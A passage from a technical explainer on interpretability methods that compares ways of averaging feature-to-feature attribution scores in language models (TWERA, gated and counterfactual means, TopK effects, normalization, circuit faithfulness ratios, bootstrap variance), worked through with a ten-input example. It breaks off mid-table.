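The gated mean suits someone looking for the edges that matter most to a model's average activity over a dataset, since a target that is almost never active has little influence on that average. But it ranks nearly all edges involving a rare topic low, even when a single source fully explains the feature for that topic. The conditional and target-weighted means don't rank edges low just because their target is rarely active. All three means are in units of the target's activation, so a target with activations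 in the hundreds will tend to have larger edge weights than one with activations below ten.

### TWERA on a feature for naming games

Another reason Ameisen and colleagues brought in activations was to filter out interference between features. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can have a large virtual weight by accident. These interference weights clutter any list sorted by virtual weight, but ERA and TWERA are zero for such pairs.

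One example is a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the name of a game as the next word. Many of the features connected to it by the largest virtual weights, ranked by magnitude, were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. Ranking the connections by TWERA instead removed many unrelated features and brought up many more that made sense. It also kept the most sensible entries from the first list, another game-naming feature and one for ultimate frisbee. The researchers judged the lists by reading the features' labels, so the comparison is evidence that TWERA gives more readable lists, but only indirect evidence that it finds the connections the model relies on.

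Ameisen and colleagues also found that many extremely small virtual weights had large TWERA values. This can happen when the source's activation is high enough. For example, a virtual weight of 0.01 and a target-weighted average activation of 50 give a TWERA of 0.5, while a virtual weight of 1 gives only 0.1 if the source rarely fires with the target and the average activation is 0.1. They conclude that TWERA relies heavily on the activation statistics and, besides removing the large interference weights, substantially changes which connections look important.

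A large TWERA from a tiny weight is not in itself an error, because the source does add 0.5 on average when inputs count in proportion to the target's activation. But it can be misread as evidence of a specific link between the two features. A source with an activation of 50 on every input has the same factor of 50 for every target, so it could appear near the top of many targets' lists without having much to do with any of them. *Circuit Insights* (2025) raises the related objection that TWERA depends on the dataset behind the statistics and is therefore unreliable as a purely weight-based method.

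*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests TWERA as a filter on a toy network that contains interference weights. The test keeps the k highest-ranked virtual weights, sets the rest to zero and measures the loss on test data. The rankings include the raw virtual weight, TWERA, how often two features are active together, and a method that learns its scores. The learned scores gave the cleanest curve of loss against k and reached a lower loss than the true model. The other rankings, including TWERA, handled the interference weights poorly. A method that learns scores for a chosen metric has an advantage in such a test, and a toy network may not be representative. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a ranking picks out the weights that matter just because its top entries are readable.

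### How conditioning removes inhibition

Source D keeps the target off on inputs 9 and 10, a fifth of the dataset. Its gated, conditional and target-weighted means are still all zero, the same as for a source that never fires.

Gating also drops B's scores of −3 on inputs 6 and 7, which is correct because the bias would keep the target inactive even without B. B's score on input 6 and D's score on input 9 are both negative, and the target is inactive on both inputs. The only difference is that removing D would activate the target, while removing B would not. Gating uses only the target's actual activation, so it drops both scores.

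An inhibitor can look more important when it is weaker. Suppose D subtracted only 0.5 on inputs 9 and 10. The total on each would be 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the target would be active and D's scores would count. D's gated mean would be −0.1 and its conditional mean about −0.17. At full strength, D suppresses the target completely, so both means are zero. The weaker D's target-weighted mean is closer to zero, at about −0.03, because the target's activation is low on inputs where an inhibitor partly suppresses it.

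This is the familiar statistical problem of selecting cases by an outcome that the variable under study helps determine. The same selection makes other sources' contributions to the target look more positive than they are. B's scores cancel over the ten inputs, but its conditional mean is +1.5. A positive conditional mean describes a source's average effect while the target is active, and is not evidence that the source usually pushes the target up.

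Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA, like attribution in general, handles inhibition poorly. Their list for the game-naming feature plots the raw virtual weight beside TWERA, so a reader could spot a strongly negative virtual weight with a TWERA near zero, but could not tell what it means. The source might always suppress its target, or the two features might be unrelated and the negative weight accidental. In both cases the features are never active together, so a filter that discards such pairs removes perfect inhibitors along with interference.

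### When the source fires without the target

Conditioning on the target also addresses only half of the surname question that Dunefsky and colleagues raised. Averaging over the inputs where the later feature is active can show whether English surnames drive it in addition to Polish ones, because the average compares all the sources that drive it. But this average excludes inputs where the later feature is inactive, so it cannot show how often the Polish-surname feature fires on them.

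Answering the other half of the question requires starting from the inputs where the source is active. The next table does this for the ten inputs, assuming that each source is active wherever its score is not zero.

| Source | Inputs with source active | Inputs with source and target active | Share of source's inputs with target active | Share of target's inputs with source active | Mean score when source is active |
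|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% | 2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 10 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% | −4 |

A is active on three of the target's four active inputs, more than any other feature. But A is also active on two inputs where the target is not, so predicting the target's activity from A alone would be wrong on two of A's five active inputs. The target is active whenever C is, but C is active on only one of the target's four active inputs.

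Averaging over the source's active inputs preserves D's inhibition, with a mean of −4. But it includes in full the 2 that A adds on inputs 9 and 10, even though those contributions change nothing, and it doesn't show how the target becomes active when the source is inactive. It also ranks C first based on one input, however rarely C fires. The two kinds of conditioning leave out different inputs, so the two percentages in the table are worth reporting together.

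One of Dunefsky and colleagues' case studies shows how much inputs on which the target feature is barely active can reveal. They tried to work out what a feature in the ninth layer of GPT-2 Small responds to, without reading any text. They started with three inputs on which the feature was active. The first was one of 13 with an activation above 11 in a sample of 12,800 prompts. Nearly all of the contribution came from the last token, through earlier features for words such as "caught" and "captured". They guessed that the feature responds to past-tense synonyms of "to catch".

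The texts that activated the feature most contained only forms of "caught", always as a participle. In a follow-up test with two short sentences, the feature's activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". An early feature for the word "caught" presumably fires on both. Its contributions on the strongly active inputs were real, but they don't show that the word alone is not enough to activate the later feature strongly. The second sentence does show this, but TWERA would give it almost no weight.

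The same case also shows a limit of scores on transcoders. When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00. The transcoders reproduced only part of the difference, so even a summary that included the second sentence would have understated it.

### Recomputing the threshold

A better rule for inactive targets is to ask what the activation would be without the source. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) do this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their model is a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters, and they describe its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 JumpReLU features. For a source that contributes s to a target with total h and activation t, the score is

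counterfactual score = t − JumpReLU(h − s)

One score subtracts the source's contribution, s, from the total, applies the threshold again, and takes the difference from the target's actual activation. The gated score is s if the target is active and zero otherwise. It is therefore zero for a source that switches the target off, and it may overstate the effect of a source that lifts the target only just above its threshold.

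The target in the ten-input example has a plain ReLU, so its threshold is zero. On input 9 the total is −3 and D contributes −4. Without D the total would be −3 + 4 = 1, so the target's activation would be 1 instead of 0, and D's score is 0 − 1 = −1. B's score on input 6 is 0 because the target stays inactive without B. The rule therefore gives different scores in two cases that gating treats the same. It also lowers A's score on input 3 from 2 to 1, because removing A lowers the activation by only 1.

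| Source | Signed mean | Gated mean | Mean counterfactual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| D | −0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |

D's value of −0.2 is much smaller in magnitude than its signed mean of −0.8, because most of the 4 that D subtracts only pushes the total further below zero. On each of the two inputs, D prevents an activation of 1.

These scores match the patching results for the same example, but a direct path doesn't require a new run of the model for each source, since subtracting s from h gives the new total exactly. However, the formula no longer factors into a virtual weight and a statistic of the activations. ERA needs one running average for each pair, which the researcher multiplies by V at the end, while the counterfactual score needs a separate calculation for every pair on every input. Turner and colleagues keep the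 amount of computation manageable by skipping inputs where the source is inactive, because removing an inactive source changes nothing, and this in effect moves the restriction from the target to the source.

Unlike gated means, counterfactual scores are also not additive. On input 1, A scores 2 and B scores 3, but the activation is only 4, so removing both lowers it by less than their combined score of 5. The four averages in the table sum to 1.8, the average activation, only because the excess on inputs 1 and 2 happens to offset D's negative scores.

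Removing one source at a time still misses redundant inhibition. If a fifth source also subtracted 4 on input 9, the total would be −7. Removing either inhibitor would raise it only to −3, leaving the target inactive, so both would score zero even though together they keep the target off. Detecting this would require removing groups of sources, and the number of groups grows very quickly with the number of sources.

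With ReLU, gating can only overstate a positive contribution to an active target, but with JumpReLU it can also understate one. Suppose the target is a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 0.9, and a source contributes 0.2 of a total input of 1. The gated score is 0.2. Without the source, the total is 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the activation drops from 1 to 0 and the counterfactual score is 1.

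### A feature explained by its negative weights

One feature in the tiny model shows why inhibition is worth keeping. It fires strongly only at newline tokens and weakly at some other whitespace. The 50 inputs that activate it most are all within repeated declarations in computer code, such as lists of class members in Java. Yet Turner and colleagues found only a weak positive weight from the newline token. The largest positive weights came from token positions, and the strongest negative ones came from other whitespace tokens.

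The position weights were misleading. Information about position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel. When Turner and colleagues plotted one against the other over 271 contexts, the slope was −0.993. Their sum was roughly constant and never exceeded about 30 percent of the input required to activate the feature. The signal that drives the feature must therefore come from the content of earlier tokens, through attention.

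In code, newlines and other whitespace attend to similar tokens, such as "public" and a closing bracket followed by a semicolon, and receive similar amounts of input from them. This input excites the feature, but other whitespace also has a negative direct weight that newlines don't have. The feature therefore needs more attention input to activate on other whitespace, and usually stays inactive there.

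A gated mean would lose much of this explanation, since most of the inhibition occurs on inputs where the feature is inactive. ERA and TWERA would also leave out the excitation, because they cover only the direct path. To find the important weights, Turner and colleagues ranked them by their effect on the model's output, which they call Fisher effectiveness, and by how much the loss changes when a weight is removed. The negative whitespace weights and the newline weight ranked highest by both measures.

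ERA and TWERA have been described as quite similar to Fisher effectiveness, based on a comparison over thousands of weights. But that comparison used a version of expected attribution with counterfactual scores for weights into features. The agreement is therefore not evidence that ordinary ERA, which counts attributions only where the target feature is active, would have found the whitespace weights.

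### Encoders that keep only the top features

In a TopK encoder, whether a target is active also depends on the totals of competing features, so recomputing one target's threshold is not enough. Suppose that k is 2, the target's total is 3, and two competing features have totals of 5 and 4, so the target is inactive. A source contributes 2 of the 4 and nothing to the target. Without this source, the competing feature's total falls from 4 to 2, and the target enters the top two with an activation of 3. The source suppresses the target completely, but neither a signed mean nor the counterfactual formula above would capture this, because the source's contribution to the target's total is zero.

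Li describes this situation with a feature's margin, which is how far its total must move, with all other totals fixed, before the feature enters or leaves the active set. For ReLU and JumpReLU, the margin is the distance from a fixed threshold. For TopK, an inactive feature enters when its total rises above the lowest total in the active set, and an active one leaves when its total falls below the highest total outside it. In both cases, the limit is zero if zero is higher. The TopK limits can move when a source changes other features' totals.

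As described earlier, Li predicted the effect of removing a source more accurately by selecting the top k again from the estimated totals. To test whether the moving limit matters, a control experiment used the same estimated totals but compared each feature with the limit from before the intervention. On the main Pythia-70M pair, with results from three intervention strengths combined, the error was 0.516 in the control and 0.033 when Li selected the top k again. Recomputing each target on its own therefore leaves most of the error.

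Gating omits a substantial part of a source's effect. On the five public TopK pairs, when removing a source changed the active set, newly active features accounted for 33 to 39 percent of the squared change in activations. These features were inactive in the original run, so a gated score leaves out the source's effect on them. Even reducing a source's activation by 10 percent changed the active set in 19 to 25 percent of cases.

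Gating also makes the edges harder to reproduce with another SAE. Li trained several SAEs of the same kind from different random starting points, then tried to rebuild the connections found with one SAE from those found with another by writing each feature as a combination of the other SAE's features. This recovered 85 percent of the connections' squared size when Li kept all of the second SAE's features, but only 47 percent when Li kept just the active ones. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the activation cutoff recovered 73 percent of that difference. A gated edge weight therefore partly reflects which features of a particular SAE happened to fall just above the cutoff.

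Rerunning the next layer is the practical choice for most researchers who want an average. For 48 interventions at one token, recomputation took 2.93 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, while Li's prediction took 10.3 milliseconds. Recomputation also accounts exactly for every feature that becomes active or inactive.

Even exact changes in activations can predict the model's output poorly. On a subject-verb agreement task, Li inserted the predicted activations into the model and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the true change. The average error was 0.285 when the active set was selected again, 0.146 when the old set was kept, and 0.237 when no change was predicted. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction changes more than the model's own activation, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess, but Li's test held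 that error fixed. On this one task and pair of SAEs, the features that became active accounted for only 8 percent of the intervention's effect on the output. A counterfactual average may therefore correctly describe how a source switches a TopK feature on and off but still exaggerate how much the switching affects the model's predictions.

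## Rare inputs with very large contributions

Source C comes first under most of the averages so far, and it owes this position to one input out of ten. Its signed mean equals A's, although the two sources behave very differently. The difference appears when one splits the mean into two factors:

mean score = (share of inputs with a non-zero score) × (average of the non-zero scores)

For A this is 0.5 × 2, and for C it is 0.1 × 10. Both equal 1.0, so a researcher who sees only the mean cannot distinguish a source that often contributes a little from one that rarely contributes a lot.

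On the direct path between transcoder features, the first factor is how often the source fires, and the second is the virtual weight times the source's average activation when it fires. The first factor doesn't depend on the target, so it helps mainly in comparing different sources. For a gated mean, the first factor is how often the source and target are active together, which varies between targets.

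A mean that depends on a single input can change greatly when that input is removed. Removing input 8 reduces every summary of C to zero, while removing one of A's five active inputs only lowers A's signed mean from 1.0 to 8/9, or 0.89. The next table shows how removing input 8 affects both sources.

| Summary | A, all inputs | C, all inputs | A, without input 8 | C, without input 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
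| Signed mean | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Root mean square | 1.41 | 3.16 | 1.49 | 0 |
| Conditional mean | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Target-weighted mean | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Squaring increases C's lead because it squares the size of C's contribution but not its frequency. Target-weighting has a similar effect because C raises the target to 9 on input 8, which also raises that input's weight. Input 8 carries half of the total weight, 9 out of 18, which is why A's target-weighted mean doubles when that input is removed. If C contributed 20 instead of 10, its signed mean would double to 2.0, but its target-weighted mean would rise from 5.0 to 13.6.

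### Why medians and trimmed means fail

The usual protection against extreme values is a robust statistic, such as the median or a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values. Both work poorly for sparse features. The median is zero for any source that is active on fewer than half of the inputs, which includes nearly all SAE and transcoder features. In the example, the medians of B, C and D are zero. A is active on exactly half of the inputs, so its median is 1, midway between 0 and 2. Removing one active input changes A's median to 0, and removing one inactive input changes it to 2, so the median is less stable than the mean here.

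A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest of the ten scores leaves A at 1.0 but reduces C to zero. Capping the highest score at the second-highest value has the same effect, because C's second-highest score is zero.

These statistics suit data in which most values carry the signal and a few extreme ones may be errors. With sparse features, most values are zero and the few nonzero ones carry the signal. For example, the GPT-2 feature for "caught" was strongly active on only about 0.1 percent of prompts, so a mean that dropped the top 1 percent of scores could easily omit everything its main sources contribute on those prompts.

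Other summaries keep the rare scores but limit or expose their influence. For the ten inputs, with signs ignored:

| Source | Inputs with a non-zero score | Median non-zero size | Largest score's share of the sum | Inputs where it ranks first | Inputs where it ranks in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2 | 20% | 1 | 5 |
| B | 40% | 3 | 25% | 4 | 4 |
| C | 10% | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
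| D | 20% | 4 | 50% | 2 | 2 |

The median of the non-zero scores describes a typical non-zero contribution, and a few extreme scores barely change it if the source is active on many inputs. But it doesn't reflect how often the source is active. A source that is active on only one of a million inputs has that one score as its median, so the median is useful only alongside the first column.

Summarizing an edge by a high quantile of its scores filters out edges that contribute on too few inputs. If a source raises its target on 0.5 percent of inputs and contributes nothing on the rest, its 99th percentile is zero, while its 99.9th percentile is one of its larger scores. The choice of quantile therefore determines how rare an edge can be before it is filtered out, and researchers should state that choice openly.

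The share of the total that comes from the top 1 percent of inputs is a warning sign rather than an edge weight, and rarity alone can make it high. If a source is active on 10,000 of a million inputs and scores exactly 1 on each, the top 1 percent of inputs account for the whole total, although no active input scores higher than another. Computing the share over only the active inputs avoids this problem, because the share then measures how uneven the contributions are, while the frequency measures how rare they are. For the same source, the top 1 percent of active inputs (100 of them) account for 1 percent of the total. If those 100 inputs scored 100 each instead, they would account for about half.

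### Counting how often an edge ranks near the top

Counting limits the influence of any one input more strictly, since each input can add at most one to an edge's count. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) used counting to summarize the image classifier InceptionV1 over ImageNet's 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes. Each unit is a channel, a detector that scans the whole image and produces a map of how strongly it responds at each position.

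For each image, one method computes the part of a target channel's map that comes from each source channel, and takes the highest value in that part as the source's influence on the target. The edge weight between a source and a target is the number of images in a class for which the source was among the five with the greatest influence on that target. An influence of 1,000 therefore adds the same amount to the weight as an influence of 10, if both rank in the top five.

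This makes the count robust but discards information. Hohman and colleagues discuss this loss for a similar count of each image's most active channels. A top-five count still includes four other channels when one dominates an image, and it omits fifteen when twenty are about equally active. For activations, they therefore switched to counting each image's channels from the strongest downwards until these made up 3 percent of the image's total activation. They kept the fixed five for influences, where a few very large values dominated less often.

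The cutoff also affects the ranking in the ten-input example. Counting only the largest contribution on each input ties A with C for last place. Counting the top two puts A first, because A often comes second to B or D. A source's count can also fall when another source's contributions grow, even if its own contributions stay the same.

Hohman and colleagues handle rarity differently, by counting within one class at a time. A connection that matters only for one class might appear on about 0.1 percent of all ImageNet images but on most images of that class. In their main example, the graph for the tench, a fish, includes a channel for hands holding fish, which draws on channels for scales, fish and people. A count over the whole dataset would have given such connections little weight. This method requires knowing in advance which inputs belong together, which is easy with labelled images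 but harder with ordinary text.

One can also count the inputs on which an intervention changes the model's answer, instead of using ranks. In a case study from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They multiplied a single neuron's activation by factors between 0 and 2, which could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of the questions. Unlike a large average effect, a majority cannot result from one extreme example.

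### Giving every input equal say

Normalizing the scores on each input before averaging keeps more detail than a count. The simplest version divides a source's score by the target's activation on the same input:

share = score / target's activation

On the four inputs where the target is active, A's shares are 2/4, 2/4, 2/1 and 0/9, and their mean is 0.75. The alternative is to divide the sum of A's scores by the sum of the target's activations, which gives 6/18, or a third.

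| Source | Mean of the shares | Share of the summed activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75.0% | 33.3% |
| B | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| C | 27.8% | 55.6% |
| D | 0% | 0% |
| Bias | −40.3% | −22.2% |

Both columns sum to 100 percent, but they rank the sources differently. C ranks below A and B in the mean of the shares, because input 8 now counts no more than any other active input. The second column is an average of the same shares weighted by the target's activation. Input 8 has half of the total weight, so C ranks first again.

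Normalization stops inputs with very large scores from dominating the mean, but inputs where the target's positive and negative terms almost cancel can then dominate it instead. Two thirds of A's 75 percent mean share comes from input 3, where the target is barely active and A's share is 200 percent. If the bias were −1.9 instead of −1, the target's activation on input 3 would be 0.1 and A's share there would be 2,000 percent. A's mean share would rise to 532 percent, although none of its contributions would have changed. The bracket feature that Ge and colleagues traced is a milder real example. Its main source has a mean share of 174 percent over three tokens because one share is 314.2 percent, while the other two are close to 100 percent.

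In their study of circuits made of MLP neurons, Arora and colleagues also divide by the target's value, but they add a step. They call the result attribution flow:

flow = (edge's score / target's value) × (target's own score for the output)

Flow multiplies the share (the source's contribution divided by the target's value) by the target's own contribution to the model's output. Suppose the target's value is 0.1, a source contributes 2 to it, and the output rises by 0.5 per unit of the target. The share is 20, the target's own score is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the flow is 1. The target's small value cancels because the share divides by it and the target's score multiplies by it. This holds when the target's score is its whole value times a gradient, as in the version that Arora and colleagues use without paired prompts. Flow is then the edge's score times the gradient from target to output.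 Computing flow from the share fails outright only when the target's value is exactly zero, although rounding errors can grow when the value is close to zero.

The cancellation also means that flow no longer weights every input equally. An input on which the path contributes 50 to the output counts fifty times as much as one on which it contributes 1. Flow mainly puts edges that lead to different targets on one scale, and it handles neurons with negative values. Weighting inputs equally as well would require dividing by the output, which can be close to zero.

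Normalizing each per-input score to a fixed range prevents it from becoming very large. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an automated system for labelling groups of features, compares two features on each prompt by the cosine similarity of their attribution profiles. Each feature has an input profile, which lists how much each input token contributes to it, and an output profile, which lists how much it contributes to each candidate output. Cosine similarity scales the two profiles being compared to length 1, so it always lies between −1 and 1. *ADAG* combines the input and output similarities on each prompt, then takes a plain average over the prompts where both features occur.

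No single prompt can dominate this average, however large its contributions are. Very small contributions could still add noise, because scaling to length 1 enlarges them. The system limits this by first discarding neurons whose score is below 0.5 percent of the output it explains. The system doesn't correct for frequency, so a pair that occurs together once with a similarity of 0.9 gets the same value as a pair that averages 0.9 over fifty prompts.

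### Ratios in tests of circuits

Averaging shares instead of dividing sums also changes the measured quality of a circuit, and the effect of small denominators on this measurement is well documented. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a GPT-2 circuit for completing sentences with the right name, which earlier researchers had found by hand. The test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains. The original work reported 87 percent.

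That figure is a ratio of means, the circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's. When Miller and colleagues instead computed the percentage for each prompt and averaged those, the result was substantially higher. A few prompts had values in the tens of thousands of percent.

In an invented example with three prompts, the full model's logit differences are 4, 4 and 0.01, and the circuit's are 3, 3 and 1.01. The ratio of means is 7.01/8.01, or about 88 percent. The percentages for the individual prompts are 75, 75 and 10,100, so their mean is 3,417 percent, even though the circuit is off by exactly 1 on every prompt. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) allows faithfulness to be defined as the average absolute or squared difference between the two scores, which has no denominator and would be 1 here. However, the result is in logits, which makes it hard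 to compare between tasks, and the squared version again gives large errors extra weight.

Even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that the average match may be partly due to overshoots and undershoots cancelling out. They recommend evaluating the worst case along with the average. The score also depended on details of the test. It rose when they ablated edges instead of whole components, and fell when they ablated at every token position instead of only at those the circuit specifies.

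Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, take a more relaxed view of the variation between prompts. They measure how much the model's preference for the correct verb form changes between the two sentences of a pair. Their measure of error is

unfaithfulness = |1 − (circuit's change / full model's change)|

where 0 is a perfect match. On one sentence pair in GPT-2 Small, which they label sample 78, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267. With a larger circuit the figure rose to about 80.

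An unfaithfulness of 80 can reflect either a small or a large gap between circuit and model, because the gap is divided by the full model's change. For verb agreement, the preference is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and circuit and model can differ by at most 2. The full model's change must therefore have been no larger than 2/80, or 0.025. A change of 0.001 would mean a harmless gap of 0.08, while a change of 0.02 would mean a very serious gap of 1.6.

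Wu and colleagues therefore looked at the gap itself. Across samples from the same template, extreme unfaithfulness occurred when the full model's change was near zero, but the absolute gap tended to be larger when that change was larger. The samples with the worst ratios were therefore generally not those with the largest errors. The same pattern appeared when they searched for a separate circuit for each sample, so it does not come from applying an average circuit to unusual sentences.

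They explain the good result with 31 edges as a coincidence. A poor approximation can agree with the true function at one point, as two different curves can cross, and a better approximation can be further off at that point. To avoid rewarding such coincidences, they also report the highest unfaithfulness among tested circuits of a given size or larger. By this measure, the 31-edge circuit for sample 78 also scores about 80.

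### Selective contribution scaling

A small denominator enlarges any error, but Wu and colleagues also use what they call selective contribution scaling to explain why circuits with the same number of edges recover a smaller fraction of the behaviour on these samples. When the model's response is stronger, the most important edges contribute much more, while the many minor edges contribute about the same.

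Suppose that two strong edges contribute 4 each on one sample and 0.5 each on another, and that ten weak edges contribute 0.1 each on both. The totals are 9 and 2. A circuit made of the two strong edges misses 1 on each sample, so its unfaithfulness, the fraction of the total it misses, is 0.11 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The same absolute error makes the circuit look much worse on the sample with the smaller total.

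The evidence is a chain of rank correlations that Wu and colleagues measured on three tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. On samples where the model's change was small, the edge scores were spread over more edges, the circuit captured less of their total size, and unfaithfulness was higher. Most of the correlations had the expected direction, but many were not significant where circuits already matched the model well.

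The mechanism cannot explain a value of 80 by itself. If every edge contributed positively and the contributions added up, a partial circuit would recover between 0 and 100 percent of the effect, and the unfaithfulness could not exceed 1. Higher values require the circuit's output to overshoot or move in the wrong direction, for instance because the circuit leaves out edges that oppose the ones it keeps. So an extreme ratio may also mean that the circuit is missing inhibition, which is a real defect if the absolute gap is large.

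Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of means for judging a circuit on a whole dataset. Researchers usually select edges by their average scores, so they are already looking for the circuit that explains the summed behaviour, and the ratio of means measures how well a circuit does this. It also penalises the circuit only lightly on samples where the model does little. But positive and negative errors cancel in it, which Miller and colleagues object to. Reporting the average absolute gap alongside the ratio of means addresses both concerns, because small denominators inflate neither figure and errors of opposite sign cannot cancel in the average absolute gap.

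### Artefact or mechanism

A rare, very large score can be misleading for reasons other than a small denominator. A gradient can be very steep at one point and flat just beside it, so activation times gradient may be many times larger than the true effect. The input may be damaged or duplicated text. Models also tend to have unusually large activations at the start of a text, which need not reflect its content. Arora and colleagues exclude attributions to the start-of-text marker from all their experiments with ADAG. A summary dominated by a score with one of these origins misleads the reader about every other edge.

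It is equally reasonable to expect real mechanisms to produce rare, very large contributions. Features are sparse, so a feature for a rare topic can receive large contributions only on rare inputs. If C is the source that recognizes this topic, its contribution of 10 on input 8 fully explains why the target is active there, and A's frequent contributions of 2 are irrelevant. A summary that suppresses rare, large scores will favour general-purpose sources that contribute a little on almost every input.

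Uneven scores can also make a circuit easier to find. Arora and colleagues found that scores for individual neurons inside the MLPs had more extreme values than scores for the MLPs' outputs, and that about a hundred times fewer units were enough for an equally good circuit. They compared neurons after averaging each one's scores over 300 training pairs, so the extreme values don't show that single inputs had extreme scores. But a single pair with a score of 300 would give a neuron an average of 1 even if its other scores were zero. Testing the circuit on 40 separate pairs guards against this, since a neuron that ranks highly because of one unusual sentence should contribute little on the others.

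When one input accounts for much of an edge's total, it is useful to check that input's raw score and its denominator, if there is one, and then to test the score with exact patching. Removing C on input 8 lowers the target's total from 9 to −1 and its activation from 9 to 0, so C's contribution there is real. If patching had changed the total by only 0.5, the score of 10 would be an error in the gradient estimate.

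The next step is to read the text and test edited versions of it. If the source feature responds to a word, one can replace that word to see whether the contribution disappears, then put the word into new sentences to see whether it returns. Its return in several sentences is good evidence of a mechanism, but if a small change in punctuation removes the contribution, it probably depends on an incidental detail of the original text.

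Inspection can thus establish whether a large score is correct on its input and suggest what triggers it, but not how often that trigger occurs. C's frequency of 0.1 comes from a single observation in ten inputs, and another ten might easily contain no such cases or two.

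## How much the result depends on the sample of inputs

An average over ten inputs is an estimate of the average over all the inputs that a model might receive. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value:

standard error = s / √N

Here s is the sample standard deviation, the square root of the summed squared deviations from the mean divided by N − 1. All ten of A's scores lie 1 away from its mean of 1.0, so the squared deviations sum to 10, s is 1.05 and the standard error is 0.33. For C, one score lies 9 above the mean and nine lie 1 below it, so the squared deviations sum to 90, s is 3.16 and the standard error is 1.0. Both means are 1.0, which is three standard errors from zero for A and one for C.

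Suppose that one in ten of all inputs resembles input 8. A new sample of ten then contains no such input with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, exactly one with probability 0.39, and two or more with probability 0.26. C's mean would be 0 in about a third of samples and at least 2 in a quarter. When the mean is 0, the estimated standard error is also 0 because all ten scores are identical, so the estimate looks exact even though the sample gives little information. Ten inputs without a contribution are compatible with any frequency of contributing inputs up to about 26 percent, since even at that frequency the chance of seeing none is 5 percent.

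Suppose a source contributes the same amount on a share p of inputs and nothing on the rest. If its mean contribution is estimated from N sampled inputs, the standard error divided by the mean is about √((1 − p)/(pN)). For rare sources, this is close to 1 divided by the square root of the number of sampled inputs on which the source is active. A relative error of 10 percent therefore takes about 100 active inputs, or a sample of about 100,000 if the source is active on 0.1 percent of inputs.

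Target-weighted means and other ratios have no equally simple formula, but the bootstrap works for all of these summaries. It draws N inputs from the sample with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, recomputes the summary, and repeats this many times. The middle 95 percent of the results form an interval, which for the signed means is 0.4 to 1.6 for A and 0 to 3.0 for C. The bootstrap also shows how often one input affects several edges. For example, A's target-weighted mean doubles without input 8, which is missing from 34 percent of resamples.

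### Small errors in scores, large changes in circuits

Most researchers report a list of edges that score above some cutoff, and a different sample of inputs can change that list far more than it changes the scores. Suppose a circuit can include only one of the sources A and C, and the one with the higher signed mean is chosen. Over bootstrap resamples of the ten inputs, A has the higher mean 49 percent of the time, C has it 41 percent of the time, and they tie in the rest, so the choice of source is almost random.

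Even when scores are precise, the set of selected edges can change with the sample of inputs. If a circuit keeps the 100 highest-scoring edges, the edge in place 100 might score 0.101 and the next one 0.100. With standard errors of 0.005, their order is nearly random, as is the order of many other pairs near the cutoff. Wu and colleagues' selection procedure also prunes edges that have lost all their connections on one side, so dropping one edge can remove others too.

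*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much edge scores vary between prompts. For the exact patching effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small, computed on individual prompts, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. For the gradient estimates of edge attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean, which the paper describes as a signal-to-noise ratio below 1. That ratio applies to a single prompt. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is 5 percent of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10 percent if the two are equal. The average scores of typical edges can therefore be fairly well determined even when the selected circuit is unstable.

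### Greater-than circuits in GPT-2 Small

Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits in GPT-2 Small for the greater-than task, in which a model must complete a sentence with a later year than the one already mentioned. They simultaneously varied the type of resampling, the estimator, the intervention, the rule for aggregating scores and the pruning. Of 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 231 in at least 10 percent of the circuits, and 94 in at least 30 percent.

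They also report that only seven edges appeared in over 80 percent of the circuits, but their list of frequencies has four edges above 80 percent and seven above 70 percent. On either count, few edges appear under most choices of method. The most frequent edge, from a late MLP to the output, was in 91.5 percent of the circuits.

Because the settings changed together, these counts do not measure the effect of the sample. Méloux and colleagues tested that effect separately. They kept the method fixed (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), drew 100 bootstrap resamples of a dataset and searched for a circuit using each one. They compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or about 0.56. They also measured the circuit error,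 the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. In a second version, they drew new datasets instead of resampling one.

| Task and model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Circuit error, bootstrap | Circuit error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
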